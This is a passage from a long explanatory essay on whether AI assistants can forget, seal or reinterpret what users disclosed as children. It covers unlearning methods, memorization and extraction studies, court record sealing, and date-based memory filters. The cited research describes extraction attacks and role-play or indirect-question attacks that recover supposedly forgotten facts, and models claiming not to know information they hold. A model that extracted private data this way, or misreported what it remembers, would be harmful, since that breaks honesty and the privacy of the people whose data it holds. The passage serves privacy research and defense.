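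OpenAI promises to delete only the information that the summary shows, and the summary may not show everything. ChatGPT could also relearn what she said at 14 from her adult chats, because some of them will contain replies that drew on it.

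## Removing a disclosure from a trained model

A company that has deleted the girl's words from her chats, notes and backups may still have a model trained on them. Each training text changes a great many of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and later texts change the same weights again, so there is no separate entry about her uncle for an engineer to find and delete.

### Whether children's chats reach training

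Most of the public evidence comes from privacy policies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a peer-reviewed study by King, Klyman and colleagues, examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include minors' chats.

Of those four companies, only Google stated in its policy that it trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds who opt in. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon did not say how they treat teenagers' chats, and King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably handle them like everyone else's. The inference is weakest for Amazon, because the study's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether Amazon accepts teenagers. Microsoft said it does not train on signed-in users under 18. Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not verify ages before people created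 accounts.

For ChatGPT there is little doubt, because the setting that allows training on a teenager's chats is on by default when the account is linked to a parent's. OpenAI says only the parent can change the setting while the accounts are linked, so a girl who wanted to keep her complaints about her father out of training would have to ask him to switch it off. She could unlink the accounts, but OpenAI would then notify him.

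The setting allows OpenAI to train on chats, but that doesn't mean it has trained on any particular one. Companies may also edit chats before training, though only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details. Even without names, a detailed account of one family can identify it. None of the policies made clear whether saved memories are also used for training.

### How a model memorizes a passage

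A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training texts. After each batch of text, software adjusts the model's weights to make the real next word more likely. Most of what the model learns this way is general. Once it has trained on thousands of chats from teenagers who are angry with their parents, one more chat makes almost no difference. But a model can also memorize a passage, meaning it can produce the passage and could not have done so without training on it.

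Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a standard way to measure this. The memorization score of a passage *x* is

mem(*x*) = P(correct, trained with *x*) − P(correct, trained without *x*)

where each term is the probability that a model completes the passage correctly.

Suppose the girl wrote her uncle's unusual full name in a sentence about what he did. If models trained on her chat supply the name 30% of the time, and models trained on everything except her chat supply it 1% of the time, the score is 0.29. For "I hate my dad", both would do about equally well, so the score would be close to zero.

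Atypical examples tend to score highest because nothing else in the data would lead a model to the right answer. The named accusation is therefore the most exposed of the four disclosures. The penicillin allergy and the skipped meals are much less exposed because many other people mention the same things.

Research on public models suggests that the risk of a model reproducing any one remark is low but not zero. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names and phone numbers, some of which appeared in only one document. A year later they found that the open model GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of its training data when given the text just before it. The rate rose with the size of the model, the length of the prompt and the number of times a passage appeared in the data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that models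 generate a passage that appears ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once.

Comparable figures don't seem to exist for people's chats with a commercial assistant. A remark the girl typed once is probably safe from anyone who doesn't already know most of what she wrote. The memory feature could change this. If the software adds the note "Hates her father" to the input of 300 conversations, and the company trains on those inputs in full, the model trains on that note 300 times.

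### Exact removal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define machine unlearning by comparison with a model that never had the data. Call the full training data *D* and the part to remove *F*. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. A common version requires that, for every set *A* of possible models,

P(unlearned model in *A*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(retrained model in *A*) + *δ*

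and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller *ε* and *δ* are, the closer the match, and at zero it is exact.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically, but it is expensive. Stanford University's AI Index estimated the cost of training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, at about $170 million. A company could save up deletion requests and retrain once for all of them, but it would still have to discard the old model and lose the money spent on it.

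*Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, introduced an exact method that needs less computation than full retraining. It is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". The company splits its data at random into *S* parts and trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on every answer. When someone asks for a deletion, the company retrains only the model whose part contained the data. It can also save copies of each model during training and restart from the last copy saved before training reached the deleted text.

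The savings shrink quickly as deletions accumulate. A given part escapes one randomly placed chat with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and escapes *n* of them with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*n*. The expected number of parts to retrain is therefore

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*n*)

With 20 parts, this gives:

| Chats to delete | Parts to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 19.9 |
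| 1,000 | 20 |

Someone who used an assistant for four years of her childhood could easily have more than 100 chats. The company could put all of one person's chats in the same part, so that her request affected only one model. But *n* would then refer to people instead of chats, and 100 requests at once would again affect nearly every part.

Bourtoule and colleagues also consider a company that can predict which data people will want to delete. Such a company could put all minors' chats in one part, then remove the chats of any number of users who have since grown up by retraining only one model. But if it can identify minors' chats before training, it could leave them out instead.

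SISA is also poorly suited to large language models. Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy on complex tasks. Combining the models' outputs by vote works much better for choosing a label than for writing a paragraph. A company also cannot apply SISA to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a newer method that keeps a single model. During training, the software records the order of the texts, the random choices and the other settings, and saves the model at intervals. To delete some texts, it returns to a model saved before the first of them was used and repeats the run from there with blanks in their place. For models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run with the same blanks.

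The match is exact, but the deletion is rarely quick. If the deleted texts fall at *m* random points in the run, the software has to repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run, which is half for one text and 95% for 20. Deleting a random 5% of the texts from the largest model's run took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Deletions near the end of a run require less repetition, but in a test on a smaller model, removing 1% of the texts from late in the run still meant repeating 41% of the steps. The company also has to keep the records from the start, so this method cannot help with existing models either.

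### Adjusting the weights instead

Approximate methods change the finished model's weights with a short period of extra training. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual adjustment so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and makes smaller changes once the model is unlikely to give it. Other methods train the model on random words in place of the real ones, scramble its internal response to the topic, or train it to answer that it doesn't know. Most also include some ordinary training on other texts to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

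These methods take far less computation than retraining, but it is hard to tell whether they have removed the information or only made the model less likely to state it. Many tests ask the model a question once and take its most probable answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked repeatedly and let the answers vary, as they do in commercial chatbots. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, to compare each method with a model that had never trained on those authors. The table shows how often at least one answer revealed the fact, at the setting that made answers vary most.

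| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the authors, nothing removed | 29% | 89% |
| Retrained without the authors | 17% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 11% | 55% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4% |

The retrained model has nothing to leak, so its 62% comes from lucky guesses, such as what kind of books an author writes. The fair measure of NPO is therefore the share of the gap between the first two rows that it closes. After 128 attempts, that is 14 of 26 percentage points, or about half.

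RULE repeatedly questions the model during unlearning and trains it against whatever answers still leak. It scores far below the retrained model, so it also blocks correct guesses that an uninformed model would make. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition, this is suppression, not unlearning. A woman who only wants to stop people from extracting her uncle's name might reasonably prefer RULE to retraining if it worked as well on real chats. I doubt it would, because these results come from testing a model with 1 billion parameters on short factual questions. On a set of news articles, a version of RULE scored 0.50 for leakage after 16 attempts, only slightly better than BLUR-NPO's 0.54.

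Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether the information comes back. They used six methods to make a model with 6 billion parameters forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on these texts from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the strength of the adjustment. One round of training on the forgotten texts brought accuracy back to around 77% for most of the methods.

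This is a worst case for privacy, because anyone who could retrain the model on the girl's chats would already have them. Part of the recovered accuracy is also general skill with abstracts and code, which a model that had never seen these texts would share. Training on other data also brought back forgotten material, though more slowly. That finding is more relevant to companies, which routinely keep training their models after release. Xu and colleagues also tested up to 100 deletion requests in a row, far fewer than a popular assistant would receive. With some methods and settings, the model lost much of its accuracy on everything else, and retraining did not restore it.

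Other evaluations reach similar conclusions. Yoon and colleagues cite studies that recovered supposedly forgotten content by rewording the question, asking in another language, or compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) finds that a model can stop giving an answer while its internal activity still contains the information. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that similar information may remain elsewhere in the training data, for example if the girl's cousin had also told an assistant about the uncle.

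### Whether unlearning can do what the law asks

The most prominent critique is *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by more than 30 computer scientists and legal scholars. They argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals, removing the effect of certain data from a model and stopping the model from producing certain content. Achieving one of these goals does not achieve the other.

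Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, so it may not satisfy a law that requires deletion. It can also require the company to keep information the person wanted deleted. For example, a filter that blocks an accusation against a named man needs some record of his name and of what to block.

Removing a disclosure from a model does not control what the model says. Bogen and colleagues describe a company that retrains a model without one person's data. When a user then gives the model some public facts about that person, it infers her state of health from what it learned about similar people. Similarly, a model that never trained on the girl's chats might guess from a few remarks about meals and weight that a woman once had an eating disorder.

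It is also unclear what to remove. If the girl's friend told an assistant about the uncle in her own chat, a deletion request tied to the girl's account would miss it. Training data often don't show which account they came from, so the company may not be able to find even the girl's own chats. Bogen and colleagues do not expect the technology to improve much soon. They suggest that regulators define reasonable effort and judge companies by the steps they take, without demanding perfect results.

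Triantafillou, one of the scholars in that group, has since offered a partial answer with colleagues. They separate "untraining", which removes only what particular examples added to a model, from "unlearning", which removes a whole concept or behavior. A request to delete personal data calls for untraining. On this view, if the company removes the girl's chats and the model can still guess at eating disorders, the removal has not failed, because the model would have made the same guess if she had never used the assistant.

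This is a good reply to the complaint about inference, and Bogen and colleagues concede much of it. They accept that removal alone might be enough when a person objects that the company used her data without proper consent. A woman who thinks she was too young at 14 to agree to training has that kind of objection. The distinction makes the goal clearer, but the only sure ways to reach it are still to retrain the model or to have prepared for deletion in advance.

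### What regulators have ordered

American regulators have sometimes avoided the technical problem by ordering companies to destroy the whole model. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, which the FTC said had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The company agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms built with them and pay $1.5 million. A 2023 order against Edmodo, an education platform, also required it to delete models built on children's data it had collected without proper consent. That year's order in the Alexa case barred Amazon from training its algorithms on the children's recordings it had to delete.

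These orders penalized unlawful collection from children under 13. They offer no remedy to a woman who now regrets what she typed at 14 into a service that followed the rules. Destroying a small company's model is also much less drastic than destroying one that hundreds of millions of people use. King and colleagues noted in 2025 that the FTC had not yet taken any privacy action against a major language model developer.

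European regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because it holds only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Under that view, the right to erasure would cover the company's datasets and the assistant's answers, but not the model's weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a less sweeping position that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, and that regulators have to judge this case by case. If a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, a regulator could order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that would not be enough, the model itself.

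The Board's approach fits the research on memorization better. Carlini and colleagues extracted real phone numbers from a model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models never store personal data. The Board's approach also means that the woman's rights over the weights could depend on a technical test of one particular model, and she has no means of carrying out that test. In its more practical 2025 guidance, the French regulator treats retraining as a way to honor a request when the burden is proportionate, and otherwise accepts measures such as filters on the model's answers.

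There is some precedent for accepting filters. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results without requiring it to delete the underlying data. The comparison is imperfect, because Google was pointing to pages that other people had published, whereas an AI company chose to train on the chats.

### What a company can promise

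If the woman asks at 22 whether the company's models have forgotten what she said at 14, a truthful company could tell her this:

- It will delete her chats from the data it uses for training and leave them out of future models. This works only if it can still find them, which it may not if it has already separated them from her identity. The future models must also start from scratch, since a model built on an older one's weights can inherit what the older one learned.
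- It can make its current models less likely to repeat a particular detail, such as her uncle's name, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will get the detail out.
- It cannot show that its current models are free of her influence unless it retrains them or prepared for exact deletion before training. The influence will last until the company retires those models and any built on them.
- A model is unlikely to reproduce a remark she made only once. The company could test this for specific sentences and tell her the result, though a failed attempt at extraction would not prove that the sentence had left no trace.

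When a company says only "we have deleted your data," it probably means from its memory store and datasets. A user could easily think the data has been removed from its models too.

Excluding minors' chats before training is much easier than any of this because the chats are still separate records. The company can filter them by the user's age and the date of the chat, without working out what each chat contributed to the model or relying on a request from a woman who may not remember what she said. Microsoft's stated policy suggests that a large company can do this and still offer a competitive assistant.

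Excluding minors' chats from training might make models worse at understanding teenagers, including those who hint at trouble without stating it. A company could reduce this loss by paying for conversations written for the purpose, or by recruiting teenagers with their own and their parents' consent. An exclusion rule would also miss children who gave a false age or used a parent's account, so some childhood disclosures would still reach training. To catch more of them, the company could exclude any chat that appears to come from a child, whatever age the account gives. If it excluded an adult's chat by mistake, it would lose only a little training data, and the adult would still have the chat.

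## Keeping the record but barring its use

Deleting a childhood disclosure completely is hard, and the woman cannot reverse the deletion if she later wants the record back. Sealing leaves the record in place. Courts have sealed young offenders' records for decades, so they have considerable experience with how sealing works and where it fails.

### How courts seal a childhood record

Juvenile Law Center's *Juvenile Records*, a review of American state laws, distinguishes sealing a record from expunging it. Sealing closes the record to the public but lets a few court and police staff connected with the case read it, while expunging destroys it. In practice the terms overlap, and some records that states call expunged still exist.

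Under the Texas Family Code, a court automatically seals a person's juvenile record once she is 19 if it never found that she committed a felony-level offense, she has no adult conviction for a crime punishable by jail, and she has no pending charges. People with more serious juvenile records have to apply. Once a record is sealed, the law treats the case as if it had never happened, and the person doesn't have to mention it to an employer. A judge can still let a prosecutor read the record in a capital case or when seeking a longer sentence for a repeat offender.

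Canada gives each youth record an access period, whose length depends on how the case ended. For a penalty agreed outside court, the period lasts two years from the day the young person consents, according to the law firm Edelson Law. For someone found guilty, it usually ends three years after the sentence for a lesser offence and five years for a more serious one. The *Youth Criminal Justice Act* (Government of Canada, 2002) lists who may see the record during this period, including prosecutors and the young person.

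Once the period ends, nobody may use the record in a way that identifies the young person, according to another law firm, McDougall Gauley. The national police must generally destroy their copy, while other agencies can choose whether to destroy theirs. A judge can open a surviving record for someone with a "valid and substantial interest" in it, and the person it concerns can still read it. If that person commits a crime as an adult before the period ends, the youth record becomes part of their adult record, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Youth Records* (2023).

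In England and Wales, a record matters most when it appears on the certificate that employers see when hiring for sensitive work, such as jobs with children. Legal Action Group describes the case of a man known in court as G, who received two police reprimands over incidents when he was 11 and 12. Years later he lost a job as a library assistant after withdrawing from a check that would have revealed them. In January 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that parts of the disclosure rules disproportionately interfered with the right to private life (ICCA's *Landmark Ruling in Supreme Court*). One reason was that reprimands were meant to keep children out of the criminal justice system and help them reform.

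Since November 28, 2020, certificates have no longer automatically included childhood cautions, reprimands and warnings. Unlock, a charity for people with criminal records, estimated that checks had been revealing about 25,000 youth cautions a year, around three-quarters of them for incidents more than five years old. But according to the official guidance, *New filtering rules for DBS certificates (from 28 October 2023 onwards)* (2023), a certificate must still show convictions for certain listed offences and any that led to custody, however old they are. The police also keep the cautions on their national computer and can reveal one on the most detailed type of check if they reasonably think it relevant.

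This is the court system most like what an AI company could build. The record stays in the database, and a rule determines what appears on the page someone reads.

### Automatic sealing and sealing on request

When people have to apply to have a record sealed, few do. The best figures concern adults. Michigan lets some people have old convictions set aside, and the law professors J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr used criminal and employment records from the state to study the results. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that only 6.5% of people received a set-aside within five years of becoming eligible. Law360's *Research Boosts Push For Automatic Expungements* says applicants had to get fingerprinted at a police station, use a notary, make several trips to court, and take time away from work and children.

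Within a year, people who got a set-aside earned over 22% more than their earlier wage trend predicted, mostly because those without steady work found it. Only 6% were rearrested within five years, according to UNC School of Government's *Do Expunctions Matter?*. Neither figure shows what would happen if the state sealed everyone's record. Michigan made people wait five years before applying, so most recipients had already stopped offending, and someone who goes to the trouble of applying may already have a better job in mind.

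There is much less evidence on juvenile records, partly because sealing hides the records researchers would need. Having to request sealing seems to be an obstacle here too. Route Fifty's *Uneven State Juvenile Record Laws Cause Uneven Youth Outcomes* (2019) reports that some young people must present evidence at a hearing, which usually requires a lawyer, and that in Washington, D.C., the prosecutor has a say. Nolo, a legal publisher, lists 13 states with automatic sealing for some juvenile records, but warns that only a handful of states have a truly automated system. More often, the law requires the court to seal the record, but a person still has to do it.

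Sealing can also come too late. Radice (2018), in *The Juvenile Record Myth*, argues that juvenile records should not follow people into adulthood. According to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's account of the article, almost all states allow the public some access to these records, and some publish them online. Once a private company has copied a record, a court that seals the original may have little power over the copy. An assistant may likewise have copied parts of a chat into summaries and profile entries before the chat was sealed.

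The CSG Justice Center's *Record Clearance* recommends model legislation under which the court clears a record without a petition when the court's authority over the child ends or the child turns 18, whichever is later. People whose offences exclude them could still petition. An AI company could do the same more easily than a court, since it already has the date of every chat and usually an age for the account holder.

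Most of today's memory controls require the user to find each item and act on it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested a standing rule instead. They first collected 179 incidents from 146 American adults who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the incidents by 15 kinds of information. They then built FENCE, a program that lets a user choose once which kinds to keep out of memory. FENCE excludes any later conversation that contains a chosen kind, though the assistant can still use the information during that conversation.

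Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary after-the-fact deletion, and described FENCE as easier to use and trust. The sample is small and the researchers were testing their own design, but the result fits the Michigan figures. A user trying to recall what she typed eight years ago is also in a worse position than Xu's participants, who were dealing with things they remembered.

### How a sealed memory store would work

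Suppose the company seals the girl's childhood disclosures when she turns 18. The chats and notes stay in the memory store, but the company marks each one so that the software won't use it for ordinary personalization. When she asks at 22 for help with her father's birthday toast, the software searches only unmarked memories. The note "Hates her father" never enters the model's input, so the model cannot quote it and the note cannot affect the toast's tone.

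Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, built a filter of this type for a different purpose, which was to stop an assistant from repeating in a group chat what its owner had said in private. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If *A* is that list and *V* is the set of people in the current conversation, a memory may enter the model's input only if

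*V* ⊆ *A*

which means that everyone now present was also present then. If the software cannot tell who is present, it admits only public information.

Without changes, this rule would seal nothing from the woman, because she was the only person in the conversation at 14 and still is at 22. To seal her childhood disclosures, the company has to treat her before and after 18 as two different people. The girl is then in *A*, the woman is in *V*, and the filter excludes the disclosures unless an exception adds the woman to the list. Whether it makes sense to treat her as two people is more an ethical question than a software one.

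In 79 invented scenarios, Liu's filter let no forbidden fact into the input and admitted everything it should have. This is mainly a check that the code follows the rule, because a simple test of membership leaves nothing for a model to get wrong. Several details of the design carry over to childhood disclosures:

- The software attaches the list when it records a memory, without considering what the memory says. A seal based on the date of the remark would likewise avoid having to sort sensitive memories from harmless ones. As with an expiry period, the date that counts is that of the girl's remark and not that of any later note.
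- Most of the searches apply the filter first. If the software instead fetched the ten closest matches for "father" and then removed seven from her childhood, the model would get only three memories. Filtering first lets it fetch ten that it may use.
- Some summaries combine information from several conversations and have no record of which part came from where. Liu's system cannot check these piece by piece, so it withholds them from everyone but the owner. A profile that mixes childhood and adult years would need the same treatment, or the assistant would have to rewrite it from adult chats alone.

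Liu's filter gives the same "not found" reply whether a memory is missing or barred, so that an outsider cannot learn that a barred memory exists. That is sensible when a stranger asks, and some sealed court records work similarly, but it would deceive a woman asking about her own past. The software could add one neutral line to the input, stating that records from before she was 18 exist and she can open them in her settings. The line would contain nothing about her father or uncle that could leak.

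### Exceptions and reopening

A seal with no exceptions would keep the penicillin allergy out of an answer about antibiotics. A reasonable list of exceptions might be short:

- **Her own request.** If she asks what she used to say about her father, or wants to reread the conversation about her uncle, the software opens those records for that purpose. Canada similarly lets people see their own youth records after the access period.
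- **Facts that could prevent physical harm.** The allergy would stay available for medical questions. The software has to recognize such facts, and it will miss some. But unlike a wrong label under an expiry rule, a wrong label here does no permanent damage, because the company can correct it and the record is still there.
- **A crisis.** If she writes that she cannot go on, an old disclosure about self-harm or skipped meals may help the assistant judge the risk. What she has just written should be what opens the record. If the software read all her sealed memories every time to look for signs of danger, they would go on influencing how it treats her.

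Exceptions to the seal tend to grow. A company might decide that family conflict is relevant to mental health, and that mental health is relevant to safety, until the assistant can use almost everything. The British rules avoid some of this by listing the offences that a certificate must always show. A published list of which facts the assistant may use, and in which situations, would be easier to audit than a general permission to use sealed memories when they seem important.

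An assistant could also ask before it uses an old memory. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant said it would be more acceptable if the companion "asked me before using them." Asking works well for the allergy but badly for the uncle, since the question "May I use what you told me about your uncle?" already brings him up. For disclosures like that one, the woman would have to raise the subject herself.

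What should reopen a record is less obvious. In Canada, a new crime can carry a youth record into adulthood, because the state takes repetition as evidence that the old behavior has not ended. An assistant could apply a milder version of this rule. If the woman writes at 22 that she has been skipping meals again, her earlier disclosure becomes relevant, and the assistant might reasonably offer to look at it. Merely mentioning her father should not reopen the record, or the request for a toast would unseal everything she ever said against him. The software therefore has to distinguish the return of an old problem from a mention of the same subject, and similarity search is poorly suited to that because it matches topics.

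### Telling the model not to mention something

A company could skip the filter and put every memory in the input, together with an instruction not to use the ones from childhood. This takes much less engineering but is much less reliable, because the model still processes the childhood disclosures and they can affect its response.

Xie and colleagues tested how AI systems handle requests to forget. Their tests included two models that had the whole transcript in their input, so they could comply only by acting as if they did not know the facts they were asked to forget. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 26.8% of questions about those facts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 53.6%. Neither model could have scored 100%, because the scoring generally gave credit only for facts that a model could recall when nobody had asked it to forget, but both scored well below the highest score possible.

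When the researchers tried five types of attack, such as role play and indirect questions, DeepSeek's average success rate fell to 32.9%, while Luna's stayed about the same, at 27.6%. DeepSeek scored better on plain questions, but it often claimed not to have information that nobody had asked it to forget. A blanket reply like this accounted for 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts. A woman who asked such an assistant to stop mentioning her father might find that it had also stopped mentioning her job.

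Research suggests that these instructions work worst when the model is most likely to use what it was told to avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures how much an instruction, such as to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris", lowers the probability that a model will produce the forbidden word. Among cases where that probability started at 80% or more, it fell by 90 percentage points when the instruction worked but by only 19 when it failed. Avoiding a single word is simpler than ignoring a fact about someone's life, but the result suggests that a memory about her father would be hardest to suppress in a conversation about him.

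Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told models not to mention something and then inserted other text. The forbidden idea became more accessible right after the instruction, and the effect grew when the inserted text was longer or related in meaning. An instruction about childhood memories would often sit at the top of a long conversation, where these results suggest it would work less well.

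A model that obeys an instruction to avoid a concept may still represent it internally. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple detectors to recognize a concept from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only the answers in which the model had avoided the forbidden concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detectors' scores were still up to 0.81 higher than when the prompt had never raised the concept.

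The forbidden word's presence in the instruction could explain part of that difference, but the scores also rose when the instruction described the concept without naming it. The model's answers were also closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. In the paper's example, a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives may still bring in cutting boards and chopping. An assistant told not to mention the woman's hatred of her father could similarly write a toast that never refers to it but is oddly cold.

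These last experiments used fairly small models, and stronger ones probably follow instructions better. Better wording can also help. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several instructions on five leading models. Telling the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced intrusions but also made them miss useful memories. The researchers got a better balance with a longer instruction, refined by an automatic search, to separate directly relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never treat the user's beliefs as facts. They still concluded that companies need more than instructions.

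A small failure rate adds up over years of use. If an instruction fails in a fraction *ε* of the conversations where the old memory might come up, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*

If the model fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of at least one failure in 300 conversations is 95%. At 0.1%, it is still 26%. The rate would also change whenever the company replaced the model, and she would have no way of noticing. A filter that works by date gives the same result with any model.

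Rearranging the memories is a compromise between a filter and an instruction. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues kept every memory in the input but grouped them under headings such as health, family and employment. When models could add headings as needed, irrelevant intrusions fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, and the models used helpful memories slightly more often. Excessive agreement with the user's stored beliefs hardly changed, at about 95%. Headings seem useful, but they would not bar a model from using a memory.

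The risk of sycophancy is a good reason to filter memories by date rather than by apparent relevance. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model choose which memories to include, sycophancy barely changed, presumably because an old opinion about a subject looks relevant to a question about it. A very strict similarity filter cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but only by excluding nearly everything, including most of the useful memories. A date filter would remove what the woman believed at 14, however relevant it looked, and keep the memories from her adulthood.

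### What ChatGPT offers now

The closest ChatGPT comes to sealing is the "Don't mention this again" option in the memory summary. OpenAI states that the option "reduces future references to the information" and leaves the original source in place. Reducing references is a weaker promise than filtering them out, and OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether the option keeps the information out of the model's input or only instructs the model to avoid it. The woman can also tell ChatGPT in a chat not to use something, but the same limits apply.

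The option works on one item at a time, and only on items shown in the summary. If the summary omits her uncle, she has no entry about him to select. The option therefore has the same weakness as sealing criminal records on request. It also has another, because she may not know that the information is stored, while a person with a criminal record at least knows that the record exists.

A locked chat comes closer to a seal in one respect, because ChatGPT does not use new messages in it to personalize her other conversations. But locking does not remove what ChatGPT already remembered from the chat, so if she locked the conversation about her uncle when she was 22, any earlier notes would stay in use. OpenAI also offers a project-only memory, which stops ChatGPT from drawing on outside chats within a project, or on the project's chats outside it. Neither feature was designed for childhood disclosures,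 but both show that OpenAI can already restrict which conversations ChatGPT draws on, so a separate compartment for everything before 18 looks technically feasible.

ChatGPT also separates personalization from safety. Turning off memory does not stop what OpenAI calls "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations," and these uses can apply even in a temporary chat. ChatGPT therefore already has a form of the crisis exception to a seal, though the user cannot switch it off. OpenAI does not specify on the page how old the context may be, what counts as high-risk or whether the user will find out. Texas, by comparison, names the purposes for which a prosecutor may ask to see a sealed record and requires a judge's permission.

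Whatever a seal does to the assistant's answers, the company still holds the record, which someone could steal or a court could demand.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

The state creates a juvenile record when it believes a child has done something wrong. Sealing the record protects her from the judgment of the people who would later read it, mostly strangers with power over her, such as employers, landlords and police. What a child tells an assistant is her own account, usually not of wrongdoing, and the assistant repeats it to her. The higher wages in Michigan came from employers no longer seeing convictions, so we can't use them to predict what sealing an assistant's memories would achieve. Sealing could prevent the distorted advice and unwelcome reminders that old memories cause.

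The exceptions also have a different justification from those for court records. A court has to weigh the young person's interest against the public's, so a prosecutor can sometimes open the record over her objection. Hardly anyone else has a claim to see what a girl told her assistant about skipping meals, so most exceptions to sealing that record should be ones she would choose for herself as an adult. She would plausibly choose one for an allergy warning. Her choice is less certain for a crisis, when she might object to the assistant using her past but be glad later that it did.

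### Whether growing up changes the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge whether an assistant should use an old disclosure. She argued in 2004 that privacy depends on the norms of the setting where people share information, not on keeping it secret. A later use violates their privacy if it breaks those norms. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but not to tell her employer.

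The theory describes any flow of information by five features: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. In the birthday toast case, few of these have changed since the girl was 14. The information is still about her and her father, she supplied it, and it returns to her through the same company's assistant. On this reading, turning 18 does not create a new setting, and using the old disclosure violates nothing.

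That reading leaves out why she said it. A girl who complains about her father at midnight is looking for comfort, and she would expect a friend to remember it differently from a secretary taking notes. Eight years later the assistant is helping to write a toast that her family will hear, so the receivers now include her relatives, at least indirectly, and the terms have changed from comfort to public celebration. But this would be just as true if she had asked for the toast at 14, on the morning after the quarrel, so the argument depends mostly on the change of purpose and little on her age.

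Norms for what should happen to a person's record at 18 vary across other settings. When a young patient moves to an adult doctor, her medical history should go with her, and a doctor who sealed the record of her penicillin allergy would be negligent. Juvenile courts, by contrast, close the record because they exist partly to let young people start again. People use an assistant for health, family quarrels, homework and work, so no single norm fits everything it remembers. The theory is also weakest for technologies too new to have settled norms, and nobody has yet grown up with an assistant that remembers.

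Nissenbaum's approach therefore favors using memories that fit the purpose of a request, whatever the user's age. The assistant can use what it knows about her allergy from one medical question to answer another. It can consider the skipped meals when she talks about her health, but should not when she asks for recipes. What she said about her uncle belongs in a conversation where she is again looking for help with it. A seal at 18 is a cruder rule. Because purposes are hard to recognize, it bars the use of everything she said before then unless an exception applies.

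There is still a case for sealing the record on her 18th birthday. At 14 she may have been talking under settings her father controlled, with little idea that the same record would be used when she was an adult. Her work, partner and connected apps will later lead to uses no child could have foreseen. These changes happen gradually, and 18 is only a convenient date. But because she can reopen a sealed record, a slightly wrong date does much less harm than it would if the record were deleted.

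## Keeping the record and reading it as a child's words

Sealing the record keeps the note "Hates her father" out of a birthday toast, but it doesn't make the note more accurate. When the woman reopens the record at 22, the model reads a present-tense statement about a feeling she had eight years earlier. Reinterpretation changes the note so the assistant can use it without treating it as current. A company could reinterpret the note instead of sealing the record, or do both.

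### Attaching a date and an age

The simplest version labels every memory with the date of the remark and the user's age at the time. The software already has the date of each chat. It can calculate her age from a date of birth stored once in the account, so if she signed up with a false birth year, correcting that one entry fixes every label.

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested several memory designs on invented users with scripted lives. No model wrote dated entries for events unprompted. Once the software automatically created a dated record of every event, the systems went from systematically failing questions about the past to answering them almost perfectly.

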